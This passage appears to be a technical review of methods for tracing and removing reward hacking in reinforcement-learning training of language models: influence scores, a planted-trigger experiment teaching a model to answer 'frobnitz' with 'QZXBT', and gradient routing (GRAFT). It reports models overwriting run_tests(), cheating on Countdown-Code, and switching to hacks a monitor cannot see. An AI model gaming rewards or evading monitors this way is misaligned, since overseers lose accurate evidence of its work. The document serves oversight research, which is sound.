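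$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}(s,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

The average covers states and actions sampled from the policy at the start of the round. In practice, these samples are the training buffer, so the method needs no separate validation data.

The return target is of limited use for finding reward hacking because it comes from the same reward that the policy is exploiting. A record that teaches a successful hack therefore counts as helpful. An overseer would have to use the action target instead and know which action to ask about.

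### Influence saturation in Highway

The experiments used small networks on standard control tasks. In Highway, a simulated car drives among others and is rewarded for speed and penalised for collisions. *A Snapshot of Influence* tracked how the car learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle, and examined the records with the highest influence scores for that behaviour in each round of training.

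Early in training, the top records came from almost any state, and in them the car either slowed down with a positive advantage or took another action with a negative one. Later, the top records came mostly from states like the target, in which the car was close behind another vehicle. The policy had apparently learned to treat such situations alike. As learning approached convergence, the scores of most records settled near zero and noise dominated them. The top records then had less structure, although they still paired slowing down with positive advantages. The same three phases appeared in Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm must swing itself upwards.

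The formulas predict the last phase. At the start of a round, a record's score for the action target is

$$I_i = \hat{A}_i\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient on the right shrinks as the policy becomes certain of the target action. The record's own contribution shrinks with its advantage, and shrinks further if the policy has become certain of the recorded action. In the single-choice example, this target gives almost the same scores as before once the policy takes the target action 99% of the time. About 99 in 100 records then have a score of about one millionth, and only records of the rare alternative action have much larger scores. This fits the finding that *most* scores settle near zero.

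The return target fades in another way. At the start of a round, its gradient is the average of the records' gradients, $\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_j$, so record $i$ scores $g_i \cdot \bar{g}$ and the average score is $\|\bar{g}\|^2$, the squared length of the estimated policy gradient. At an optimum, the true policy gradient is zero and $\bar{g}$ contains only sampling error. Each score also includes the term $\|g_i\|^2/n$, because record $i$ is part of the average. This term is positive regardless of what the record contains, so a good score near convergence may mean very little.

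Rescaling the advantages doesn't restore the signal. PPO implementations often normalise advantages within a batch, which keeps their typical size constant. But as real differences between actions disappear, normalisation amplifies whatever remains, including the critic's errors.

*A Snapshot of Influence* also tracked the phases with a number it calls roughness, which is low when records from similar states have similar scores. Roughness started high, dropped in the middle phase and then stayed low with small fluctuations. The paper interprets the low final value as a sign that the clusters had settled, but roughness could also be low without any clusters. The calculation first divides all scores by the largest one in the round, so if a few records have large scores and the rest are close to zero, nearly all the differences between scores are tiny and roughness is low.

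### Wrong advantages, and the gains from filtering

In FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a small grid without falling into holes, the records with the lowest scores, those most harmful to the return target, were good moves with negative advantages and bad moves with positive ones. *A Snapshot of Influence* compared the advantages used in training with estimates of the true advantages, obtained by averaging the outcomes of many trajectories. Many of the most harmful records had advantages of the wrong sign, often by a wide margin.

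In a test on single rounds, the experimenters deleted every record with a negative influence score and repeated the round from the same starting point. This mostly improved returns, whereas deleting the same number of records at random mostly lowered them. One exception was a round of Highway in which ordinary PPO got worse and filtering made performance even worse, presumably because the return target comes from the same faulty advantages as the update.

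IIF, which filters the data in every round, cut the number of rounds needed to match ordinary PPO's best result by 20% to 67% across the control tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they use the best filtering percentage for each task. In LunarLander, deleting the worst eighth of the negative records reduced the required rounds by 28% on average, while deleting all the negative records reduced them by only 9%. IIF also helped to train a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text. With about half the data deleted in each round, training converged in roughly a quarter of the time ordinary PPO took and reached a higher reward.

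The gains came from faster learning while the policy still had much to learn, so they did not require the scores to work after convergence.

### Supervised examples as the target

Shu and colleagues take their target from worked solutions that people preferred, rather than from the reward. Their method, I-PPO, deletes episodes (rollouts) with negative scores and gives more weight to those with high scores. Training stops when a buffer contains no episode with a positive score.

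I-PPO beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in 36 of 45 comparisons, which covered five language models with one to eight billion parameters, three datasets and three measures of accuracy. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems, for instance, was 55.7% with PPO and 68.3% with I-PPO. Deleting half the episodes at random did worse than I-PPO, so the influence scores carry some information. The significance tests are less conclusive than they look, because the error bars come from repeated runs of the trained model and may not include the variation between training runs.

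In an analysis directly relevant to oversight, they used GPT-4o to look for flawed reasoning in episodes that had reached the right answer. Its labels agreed with human ones in 93% of a sample of 100. The most common flaw was skipping essential steps. In mathematics, 27% of Llama's correct episodes with negative influence scores had this flaw, compared with 11% of those with positive scores. For the smallest model, Rho-1B, the figures were 30% and 19%. The final-answer reward could not have separated these episodes, since all of them were correct, so the influence scores provided information about flawed reasoning that the reward did not.

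Shu and colleagues chose PPO because GRPO makes the influence of a single rollout hard to define. A GRPO advantage depends on the whole group, so removing one rollout changes the gradients of the others. If a group has seven passes and one failure, removing the failure makes the other seven advantages zero, and the group provides no learning signal. A dot product computed from the failure's own gradient doesn't capture this effect on the other rollouts.

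### Two readings of the negative drift

In the first 100 steps of I-PPO training with Rho-1B on school mathematics, influence scores were widely spread and mostly positive. Between steps 200 and 300, negative scores came to outnumber positive ones, and the distribution narrowed around zero. In the last part of the run, up to step 382, most scores were zero or negative. Scores followed the same pattern in a longer run on competition mathematics.

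Shu and colleagues consider this useful. A model that has mastered the material gains little from training on more of its own answers, so the method deletes a growing share of them. Each step therefore takes less compute, and training stops automatically when no helpful answers remain.

The other possibility is that the scores have stopped distinguishing good episodes from bad ones. Vanishing advantages would explain why the spread of scores narrows, but not why the scores drift below zero. If late scores were independent noise around zero, about half of the 512 episodes in a buffer would have positive scores and training would practically never stop, so something must be pushing the scores down together.

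Mastery alone does not obviously make an episode's score negative. Ignoring the value and entropy terms in the loss, the score is the episode's advantage times the dot product of two log-probability gradients, one for the episode and one for the human solutions. Mastery moves the advantage towards zero, not below it, but a difference in style could make the score negative. Suppose people write "therefore" at a point where the model has come to write "so" 95% of the time. Words that the model already predicts with near certainty contribute almost nothing to the gradient for the human solutions, so that gradient increasingly comes from the places where the model and the human writers differ. A correct answer that says "so" then gets a negative score, because reinforcing it makes "therefore" less likely.

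If this is what happens, stopping may still be sensible, since further training would take the model away from human-written reasoning, but the sign of a score would reflect style as much as soundness. I-PPO's accuracy does not establish whether this happens, because I-PPO combines deletion, reweighting and early stopping. Stopping ordinary PPO at the same step would show how much the stopping rule contributes. The analysis of skipped steps does not establish it either, because it pools episodes from the whole of training, so the difference between positive and negative scores could come entirely from the early steps. Repeating that analysis on the last 100 steps would be a direct test, as would planting a behaviour whose source is known.

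As a stopping signal, the rule also doesn't depend on what the model has mastered, because advantages vanish whether every answer is a hack or every answer is an honest solution.

### Carrying influence across rounds

Scoring records one round at a time can be misleading. In LunarLander, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful to the current round but improved the policy several rounds later. Their method, RL-IF, estimates how the final policy would have differed if a record had been missing from one update.

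Leaving the record out shifts the parameters slightly, by

$$\Delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\, \nabla \ell(\theta, z).$$

RL-IF then follows this shift through every later update:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{b} H\Big)\Delta + B\,\Delta_{\text{start}}.$$

The term with the Hessian $H$ is the optimisation effect. A model at slightly different parameters has slightly different gradients, so later updates enlarge or reduce the shift. The term with $B$ is the sampling effect, where $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ is the shift at the start of the round. A slightly different policy collects slightly different data, which also changes the updates. The round that used the record has no sampling effect, because its data had already been collected. The final score is the dot product of the last shift with the target's gradient at the final policy. RL-IF can score every record in a single pass by working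 backwards from that gradient.

To test the influence scores, Liu and colleagues removed random subsets of the data, retrained with fresh rollouts and compared the actual effects with the sums of the scores. They call the rank correlation between the two a linear data-modelling score. They ran this test on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking tasks, over two rounds. For FrozenLake they removed single records instead and used an ordinary correlation, so the last column below is not comparable with the others.

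| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

RL-IF does better than TracIn, but a correlation of 0.19 is still weak. It leaves most of the variation in the effects of removing data unexplained, even over two rounds.

The sampling effect made no difference in the walking tasks but seems to have mattered in FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times higher. Liu and colleagues leave open when the effect becomes large, but reward hacking looks like a plausible case. Training on the first few answers that overwrite `run_tests()` makes such answers more common in the next round, and training on those makes them more common still. An estimate without the sampling effect would leave out this feedback.

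RINSE, the filtering method built on RL-IF, uses only the optimisation effect to save time. It trains normally for a window of up to five rounds, scores all the records in the window, deletes the most harmful and repeats the window without them. Across six control tasks, it needed on average 43% fewer rollouts than PPO to reach the same performance. The scoring and repetition made each round take 62% to 128% longer, so on two of the tasks RINSE was slightly slower than PPO overall. On a toxicity task like the one above, it was more than three times as fast as standard training.

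### Whether earlier rounds end the silence

RL-IF might still help an overseer after the gradient signal fades, by attributing the model's final behaviour to earlier rollouts. Once the coding model hacks every problem, new rollouts produce no useful gradients, but the rollouts from which it learned to hack produced large ones.

This only partly works. The record's own gradient is now large, but RL-IF still uses the target's gradient at the final policy, where it has shrunk. The shift also fades as training continues. We can calculate both effects for the single-choice policy, whose log-odds of hacking rise at the rate $p(1-p)$ under idealised training. Here, a small shift grows or shrinks in proportion to the speed of learning. Between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$ the speed falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, so only 4% of the shift remains. The gradient of the hacking rate is also $p(1-p)$, which reduces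 the influence score by another factor of 25.

A hack sampled at $p = 0.5$ has a local score of 0.0625, leaving out the learning rate. Its score measured at the final policy is about 0.0001, which is about 600 times smaller but still about 100 times the local score of a hack sampled at $p = 0.99$.

The small number is correct for RL-IF, which measures how the final policy would differ without a given rollout. If one early hack had been missing, the policy would have found the exploit slightly later and ended up nearly the same. This is the problem of near-copies again, except that the copies are spread over time. TracIn's sum is more useful to an overseer who wants to know how the habit arose, because it measures each rollout's effect when it happened, so the early hack's score stays at 0.0625.

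The length of the window is another obstacle. If hacking took over in round 50, a five-round window ending at round 200 contains only rollouts from after saturation, and carrying their tiny gradients forward does not help. On the walking tasks, the benefit of RINSE levelled off at a window of around five rounds. Longer windows also need more storage, since RL-IF uses the parameters at every update. At 32 updates per round, as in the toxicity experiment, five rounds of training a seven-billion-parameter model would require 160 copies of 14 gigabytes each, or 2.2 terabytes, although training only a low-rank adapter greatly reduces this.

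It is easier to record the evidence while it exists. Garima and colleagues suggest computing the training gradients at each checkpoint in advance and compressing them by random projection, so that an overseer can later compare them with the gradient of any target. Storing 8,192 two-byte numbers per rollout would take about four gigabytes for a run of 500 steps with 512 rollouts per step. The overseer would also have to keep checkpoints from the same period, because the target's gradient has to be computed on the model as it was then.

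## A planted behaviour as a test of gradient attribution

Stored gradients are worth keeping only if influence scores can identify the rollouts that caused a behaviour, and in an ordinary training run nobody knows which rollouts those were. Nautiyal therefore planted a behaviour with a known cause in a GRPO run and tested whether gradient methods could find that cause. The resulting open-source test kit, BehaviorTrace, also includes rankings that contain no information about the behaviour, and these did about as well as the gradient methods.

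### The trigger and the bonus

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". The model first had 200 steps of supervised fine-tuning on ten examples of the pairing, so that reinforcement learning would have something to reward. It then had 1,000 steps of GRPO, each with four prompts and four answers per prompt. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts received a bonus of 8 if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find these boosted rollouts.

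To check that these rollouts cause the behaviour, Nautiyal retrained the model without them and counted how many of 20 held-out "frobnitz" prompts still produced QZXBT. The count fell by seven, three and six in three runs with different random seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts didn't change it in any run. The check used an earlier version of the experiment in which the bonus lasted throughout training, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't test the exact setup. In one run, the model still wrote QZXBT on about 13 of the 20 prompts after the removal. The warm-up presumably caused most of those outputs, and no attribution method limited to the reinforcement-learning rollouts could have traced them.

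The published base rates also imply that the behaviour was close to saturated for most of the early window. About 47% of the window's rollouts got the bonus in two of the main runs, and 43% in the third. Since only half were eligible, roughly 94% and 86% of answers must have contained QZXBT.

When all four answers in a group contain QZXBT, a lottery decides which ones get the bonus. The chance that some get it and others don't is $1 - 2 \times (1/2)^4$, or 87.5%. In that case, leaving aside any other reward, GRPO raises the probability of the answers that got the bonus and lowers that of the others, though all four show the same behaviour. Only the advantage, not the text or the score gradient, shows which answers got the bonus.

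### Ranking by gradient size

For the main comparison, Nautiyal computed one gradient per training step and assigned it to all 16 rollouts in that step. Each method ranked the run's 16,000 rollouts and selected the top roughly 1,500, the number that had received the bonus. A method's precision is the share of its selected rollouts that had received the bonus.

To save memory, CountSketch compresses each gradient by adding every entry, with a random sign, to one of 65,536 running totals. An earlier version of the code kept only the gradient entries for the first 65,536 parameters. Those parameters cover about 43 rows of the embedding table, which stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The row for QZXBT was not among them, so no attribution method could have worked on that data.

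| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine or dot product with the target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style (also corrects for correlated gradients) | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn at saved checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only, no target | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Best possible with one gradient per step | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

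Gradient size alone scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance, and in two of the three runs it beat every method that used a target. Normalising the gradients, as GAS does, left the results unchanged to three decimal places.

Ranking by gradient size works so well because of zero-variance groups. This run had no KL penalty, so those groups contributed no gradient, while GRPO gave every mixed group advantages of the same typical magnitude. A step's gradient was therefore large when many of its groups were mixed. The bonus lottery produced mixed groups for 200 steps and then stopped, so ranking by size finds that window, which contains all the boosted rollouts. A method that picked at random from within the window would have a precision of 0.47 in the first run. A score of 0.42 is consistent with taking about nine picks in ten from the window without distinguishing between the rollouts inside it.

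When Nautiyal restricted the ranking to the window, every method, including a random one, came within 0.03 of the base rate. They could hardly have done better, because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient. A method could beat the base rate only by preferring steps in which the lottery had boosted more rollouts than usual. A baseline modelled on the single-round approach of *A Snapshot of Influence* scored zero over the whole run only because it picked late rollouts, none of which had a bonus.

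Fading gradients can therefore make a detector look better than it is. The cause came early, when the gradients were largest, so any measure that grew with gradient size seemed to locate it. Suppose the coding model learns to overwrite `run_tests()` between steps 20 and 50, and its gradients then vanish. A detector designed to find improvements in variable naming might also pick steps 20 to 50, because that is when the model was learning.

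### Fluency as a substitute for the behaviour

Comparing rollouts within a step requires a separate gradient for each. The training logs hold only hashes of the answers, not their text, so Nautiyal generated new groups of answers from the checkpoint at step 100, and the model was never trained on these. The label is also different, because a method now has to rank answers that contain QZXBT above answers from the same group that don't, whether or not they would have earned a bonus. This tests whether the behaviour can be recognised from gradients, which is easier than finding its cause. A text search would recognise this behaviour perfectly. Methods are scored by AUC, the share of such pairs they rank correctly, and guessing gives 0.5.

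Ranking the answers by fluency, measured as the mean log-probability of their tokens, worked at least as well as ranking them by any gradient method. On 882 pairs from the third run, fluency had an AUC of 0.724 and gradient size 0.721, while two cosine measures had 0.669 and 0.652. On the checkpoints from the other two runs, fluency had an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80.

We can see why with a simple model. Suppose two answers differ only at one position, where the model writes QZXBT with probability $p$ and some other token with probability $1-p$. The answer with QZXBT then has a log-probability higher by

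$$\log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0 at $p = 0.5$, 2.2 at $p = 0.9$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.99$. Once a model nearly always shows a behaviour, an answer without it is improbable by definition, so anything that tracks probability also predicts the label. Early in training the relation is reversed. When the coding model hacks 1% of the time, the hacks are the improbable answers, and a detector that had really learned to recognise fluency would flag the honest ones.

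Gradients do track probability, as Yang and colleagues found, but this makes the result for gradient size puzzling. Fluent answers should have smaller gradients. Yet if Nautiyal's ranking puts larger gradients first, as it does for whole steps, the QZXBT answers had larger gradients despite being more fluent. A difference in length could explain this, since short answers tend to have larger gradients, but BehaviorTrace does not control for length.

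The evidence that saturation causes the fluency problem comes from three checkpoints. QZXBT appeared in 91% to 93% of answers from two of them and 82% of answers from the third. Fluency predicted the label least well at the third checkpoint, as expected from the simple model. But each checkpoint came from a separate training run, and other differences between the runs could have produced the same order.

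All three checkpoints were also from step 100, in the middle of the bonus window, when rewards within groups still differed. The experiment therefore has no per-rollout results from before the behaviour became common or after the reward differences ended. It supports the idea that score gradients lose their meaning at saturation, but doesn't track how this happens over time or test what happens to individual rollouts when their advantages vanish.

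Saturation also reduced the amount of usable data. If the rate were the same for every prompt, about 55% of groups of four would contain both kinds of answer at a rate of 82%, but only 25% would at a rate of 93%. Nautiyal wanted at least 100 pairs with matched fluency from each checkpoint and got 136 from the least saturated one, but only 87 and 86 from the others.

### Results that change from run to run

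Nautiyal tried to remove the influence of fluency in two ways. The first was to change the target to the difference between the gradients of two sentences that were identical except that one contained QZXBT and the other a neutral word. Nautiyal then used a linear regression within each group to remove the part of a method's scores that fluency could predict. The table shows the resulting AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

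| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (cosine with the target) | 0.49 (0.42 to 0.57) | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.69) |
| Size only | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.43 to 0.62) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.79) |

Direction beats guessing in two runs, and size beats guessing in two runs, but not the same two. Before running the test, Nautiyal set a criterion that required direction to beat both guessing and size, with a confidence interval no wider than 0.15. No run met this criterion, though the second came closest, with an interval 0.152 wide.

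New answers from the same checkpoint could also change the result. A second set from the seed-1 checkpoint gave 0.526 for direction, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Nautiyal concludes that a single run can't settle whether the method works. That seems right, but sampling noise alone could explain the change. The first interval implies a standard error of about 0.04, and if the second set was equally noisy, the gap of 0.10 is less than two standard errors of the difference. The five sets of answers average 0.54 for direction. A real but weak signal of that size would pass the test in some sets and fail it in others. Some sets would also pass if there were no signal, though less often.

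The training runs differed by more than sampling noise. All three used identical settings, but their final models wrote QZXBT on 20, 8 and 14 of the 20 held-out prompts.

Supervised learning has the same instability. *f-INE* (2025) reports that shuffling the data differently changes the influence scores and therefore which examples a method selects. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the data affect the distribution of models that training could produce, instead of a single model. Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, because each run also generates its own data.

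No one seems to have published a replication of BehaviorTrace by early December 2026, but tests in other settings also give weak results. Liu and colleagues found a low correlation between TracIn and actual retraining on the walking task Ant, with a margin of ±0.10, so TracIn did not clearly beat a random ranking.

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, examined the related problem of deciding which step of a failed episode an agent should redo. One method scores steps by how probable the agent's action looks once the outcome is known. In 23 of 30 failures, it chose the same step as a rule that picks the action the model was least confident about. Taking a better action at the chosen step raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action. This was only 3.3 points more than the same procedure achieved at a randomly chosen step, a difference within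 the noise. Most of the apparent benefit thus came from choosing a better action, which did not depend on the scores, much as most of the step-level precision in BehaviorTrace came from gradient size.

Zhang also tested how reliably replaying an episode measures a step's causal effect. Even with 16 replays per action, two independent measurements of the same 172 steps had a rank correlation of only 0.33. Noise in these measurements may therefore explain some of the disagreement between attribution methods and measured effects.

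### Evidence in single tokens

In all three of Nautiyal's runs, the gradient of the QZXBT token alone aligned with a target built from places where the model had written QZXBT in its own answers, with cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. With a target that put QZXBT at the very start of a reply, where it does not usually appear, the cosines were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. Both targets involve the same token, so sharing an entry in the embedding table can't by itself explain the alignment, which also requires a matching context.

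Kim and colleagues found a practical effect of a mismatched target when they examined the examples LESS had selected for a benchmark with single-letter answers. The selection was meant to find examples that teach the relevant skills, but examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in it as in the original pool.

The token-level result does not yet provide a detector. Nautiyal measured how well the trigger token's gradient aligns with the target, but not whether it aligns better than the gradients of the other tokens in the answer. An overseer would need that comparison to find a behaviour whose location is unknown.

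More evidence for working with tokens comes from supervised fine-tuning. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a four-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each fact. The useful evidence in a document sat in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document buried it. Because the usual loss, $-\log p$, gives almost no gradient for confidently predicted tokens, even those that state the fact, they replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients are related by

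$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

so the new loss removes the factor that shrinks as the model becomes certain.

In the hardest version of the function task, each of 50 facts had 50 documents, and the data also contained distractors that imitated the wording of the test question. The dot product of gradients recovered 1% of the right documents. Scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, changing the loss alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

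Changing the loss addresses a form of decay unrelated to advantages. In the earlier example of one confident hack token among 20 uncertain variable names, using log-odds would raise the cosine with the hack's direction from 0.0045 to 0.22, if nothing else had changed. Scoring the tokens separately would remove the variable names from the comparison. But the actual training update still contains the factor $1-p$, as well as the advantage, so the corrected score measures how closely an answer resembles the target and no longer estimates how much the answer changed the model.

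The method also depends on the behaviour having a few identifiable tokens. Yu and colleagues found that BM25, a word-matching search, did well on their tasks because each fact contained distinctive words. Overwriting `run_tests()` also involves distinctive words, since the function's name has to appear. Flattery can be spread across a whole answer, and Nautiyal leaves open whether token-level scores would work on such behaviour.

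### The checklist

Nautiyal turns the failures into six requirements for anyone testing attribution in reinforcement learning:

- The method must beat a ranking by gradient size that uses no target.
- The test must leave room between chance and the best achievable score.
- The compressed gradients must cover the parameters and tokens involved in the behaviour.
- The target must come from contexts in which the behaviour actually occurs.
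- The method must beat a ranking by fluency, and the analysis must control for fluency.
- The results must cover several training runs and several sets of generated answers.

An evaluation could meet all six and still be misleading about convergence, because none of them requires measurements at different stages of training. Scoring several sets of new answers from one run at each of steps 25, 100, 200 and 500 would show whether direction carries information before saturation and loses it afterwards. Keeping the text of the original rollouts would also help, because the test could then use the answers that trained the model. Using a larger model and a behaviour that takes more than one word would make the result more relevant to reward hacking, where the overseer has no known word like QZXBT to search for.

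## Gradient routing when the gradients run out

Attribution methods search for the rollouts a model learned from. Gradient routing instead controls where in the network the model stores what it learns, so that a developer can delete that part later. Deletion needs no gradient, so a behaviour that was routed correctly early in training can still be removed after every advantage has vanished. The method is weakest when choosing where to send each update, and whether those choices stay reliable late in training depends on what determines them.

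### Training a part to throw away

*Gradient Routing* multiplies the gradients in the backward pass by a mask chosen for each piece of data. The forward pass does not change, so every prediction still uses the whole network. Usually, the developer adds extra neurons to the model, trains on all the data while letting data with the unwanted content update mainly those neurons, and then deletes the added neurons.

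One experiment applied gradient routing to a small language model trained on children's stories, to try to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, routing removed more of the ability than filtering, which discards the labelled stories and trains on the rest. This is surprising because the unlabelled forest stories went through ordinary training in both cases. Routing also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the other stories.

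The proposed explanation is absorption. The labelled stories create features in the extra neurons that are useful for the whole topic. Those features also help predict the unlabelled stories, which lowers the error on them, so the rest of the network receives a smaller gradient for learning the same features. Absorption therefore depends on that gradient shrinking, and on the extra neurons being active on unlabelled data. DEMix, an earlier design in which each domain has its own module and only one module runs at a time, doesn't meet the second condition, and it removed the ability only when every forest story had a label.

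*Gradient Routing* also tested the method in reinforcement learning, on a five-by-five grid where an agent earned reward for reaching either a diamond or a ghost. The developers wanted the agent to reach only diamonds, but they could see which it had reached in only some episodes. An agent penalized for visible ghosts learned to avoid them and seek out the hidden ones. With routing, each labelled episode updated either a diamond module or a ghost module, and the diamond module used alone did well with labels for 5% of squares, while the other methods needed about six times as many.

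### Gates set by labels and gates set by gradients

A gate is the rule that determines which parameters a rollout may update. A label-set gate relies on something outside the gradient, such as a person, a keyword search or a language model that reads the answer. If the coding model overwrites `run_tests()`, a search for that function name finds the hack whether the rollout's advantage is 2.65 or zero. When the advantage is zero, there is no gradient to route, so none can leak into the wrong part of the network.

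Suppose a gradient-set gate sends a rollout to the removable part when the dot product of the rollout's gradient and a reference direction for hacking exceeds 2. In the earlier two-parameter example, a hack that is the only pass in its group has a dot product of 7.9, so it goes to the removable part. When seven of the eight answers are hacks that pass, each has a dot product of 1.1, and all seven update the part that the developer means to keep. Each of those updates is small, but their advantages add up to 2.65, the same as the lone hack's advantage. A gate that uses the cosine of the score gradient avoids this problem but is sensitive to format and fluency, as the cosine is.

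A label-set gate misroutes updates when its labels are wrong. *Steering RL Training* (2025) built a real version of the `run_tests()` environment around LeetCode programming problems. Qwen3-4B, an open model, discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. After training, it hacked in 79% of its answers, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but overwrote the tests anyway. Even when a perfect monitor discarded every hack from the updates, hacking still rose to 0.9%. The paper's definition of a hack excluded correct answers that also overwrote the tests, so those answers kept reinforcing the overwriting. Under routing, they would update the part of the model that stays.

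Even with perfect labels, training on honest answers can reinforce hacking. In a group with seven hacks and one honest failure, the failure gets a large negative advantage, −2.65. The gate correctly labels it as honest and lets it update the part of the model that is kept, and this update makes honest attempts less likely.

### How GRAFT divides the update

Ward and colleagues deal with this problem in their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT). It freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. For Qwen3-8B, the two together amount to about 0.7% of the model. Each training step then works as follows:

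1. With both adapters switched on, the model answers prompts from the environment that has the loophole, and a monitor flags some answers as hacks.
2. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, with their gradients doubled.
3. With only the retain adapter switched on, the model answers prompts from a separate "anchor" environment, and those answers update the retain adapter.

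After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The monitor never changes a reward in the main environment, so evading it doesn't increase the model's reward. The doubling makes up for the masked half of the update. Without it, training would reinforce detected hacks less than undetected ones, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

GRAFT also changes how it computes the advantage. It leaves flagged answers out of the average reward used as the baseline, but still divides by the standard deviation of the whole group.

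| Group of eight | Answer | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in GRAFT | Adapters updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flagged hack, 1 honest solution, 6 failures | Hack | +1.73 | +1.98 | Forget |
| | Honest solution | +1.73 | +1.98 | Both |
| | Each failure | −0.58 | −0.33 | Both |
| 7 flagged hacks, 1 honest failure | Each hack | +0.38 | +3.02 | Forget |
| | Honest failure | −2.65 | 0 | Both |

In the second group, the honest failure now has no effect. Ward and colleagues made this change because the retain adapter otherwise gets advantages that are negative on average, which they found made it less stable. They add that the change should leave the learned policy roughly the same, because policy gradients don't depend on the baseline. But that result holds only for a sum over all answers, and the mask removes the flagged ones from the retain adapter's sum.

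We can work out what the baseline does there. Let $P_U$ be the probability that an answer is unflagged, and $m_U$ the average reward of unflagged answers. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, a baseline $b$ gives the retain adapter an expected update of

$$\nabla(P_U\, m_U) - b\,\nabla P_U = P_U\,\nabla m_U + (m_U - b)\,\nabla P_U.$$

The first term on the right improves the unflagged answers, and the second changes how common they are. When most answers are successful hacks, the ordinary baseline is close to 1 and well above $m_U$, so the second term makes unflagged answers rarer and hacking more common. GRAFT's baseline estimates $m_U$ instead, so the second term disappears. The first term still has the factor $P_U$, so the retain adapter can learn less from this environment as flagged hacks become more common.

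The optimiser also needs a change, because Adam would otherwise rescale each adapter's gradient to its usual size and cancel the masking and the doubling. If the monitor flagged 95% of answers, the few unflagged ones, including any undetected hacks, would produce a full-sized step in the retain adapter. GRAFT therefore takes Adam's scale from the gradient each adapter would have had without routing. This does not help if the unrouted gradients shrink as the advantages vanish, because the scale shrinks with them. The anchor answers also contribute to the retain adapter's scale, and may keep it from shrinking while the policy is still learning from the anchor environment.

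### Results with an incomplete monitor

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code, where the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The model returns both a solution and the test that checks it, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check that each number appears exactly once, or changing the problem. The monitor caught every replacement test that always passes, but no other kind of hack.

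With a penalty on flagged answers, Qwen3-8B stopped writing trivial tests and instead removed the number check in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the model wrote trivial tests in up to 38% of its answers while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model on a version of the task without the loophole. Training both adapters on everything and then deleting one left hacking at about 22%, so most of the reduction came from routing.

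GRAFT's lead depends on the setting, however. When only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. This method adds a request for the hack to the prompts during training, removes it afterwards, and needs no training-time monitor.

The same pattern appeared in six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor missed "indeed". When trained with penalties, the model learned to say "indeed" all the time. Across the six environments, GRAFT had the lowest hacking rates of the methods tested, but models trained with it often did worse on the intended task than models trained with penalties. GRAFT often reduced hacking considerably even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the hacks it could recognise.

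The result depends on which hacks the monitor can recognise. In an addition task with the same bonus words, the deployed model hacked at a rate of about 60% when the detectable and undetectable words were swapped. The forget adapter evidently did not generalise from the detected hacks to the others.

Ward and colleagues ran a supervised experiment, which uses no advantages. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained reward hacking, and a fifth of those hacks were labelled. The researchers then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, whereas the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of tasks. A model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. Each method had only one training run, and without the cheating prompt most methods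 were hard to tell apart. Every recorded attempt has a coefficient of 1 in supervised training, so the labelled hacks kept supplying more gradient than they could in a saturated reinforcement-learning run.

### When every answer is a hack

The Countdown-Code result provides little evidence about saturation, because at most 38% of the full model's answers used the main hack, which left the retain adapter plenty of honest attempts to learn from. Ward and colleagues warn that in some settings the full model eventually produces only hacks. The intended behaviour then never appears in a rollout, so training cannot reinforce it.

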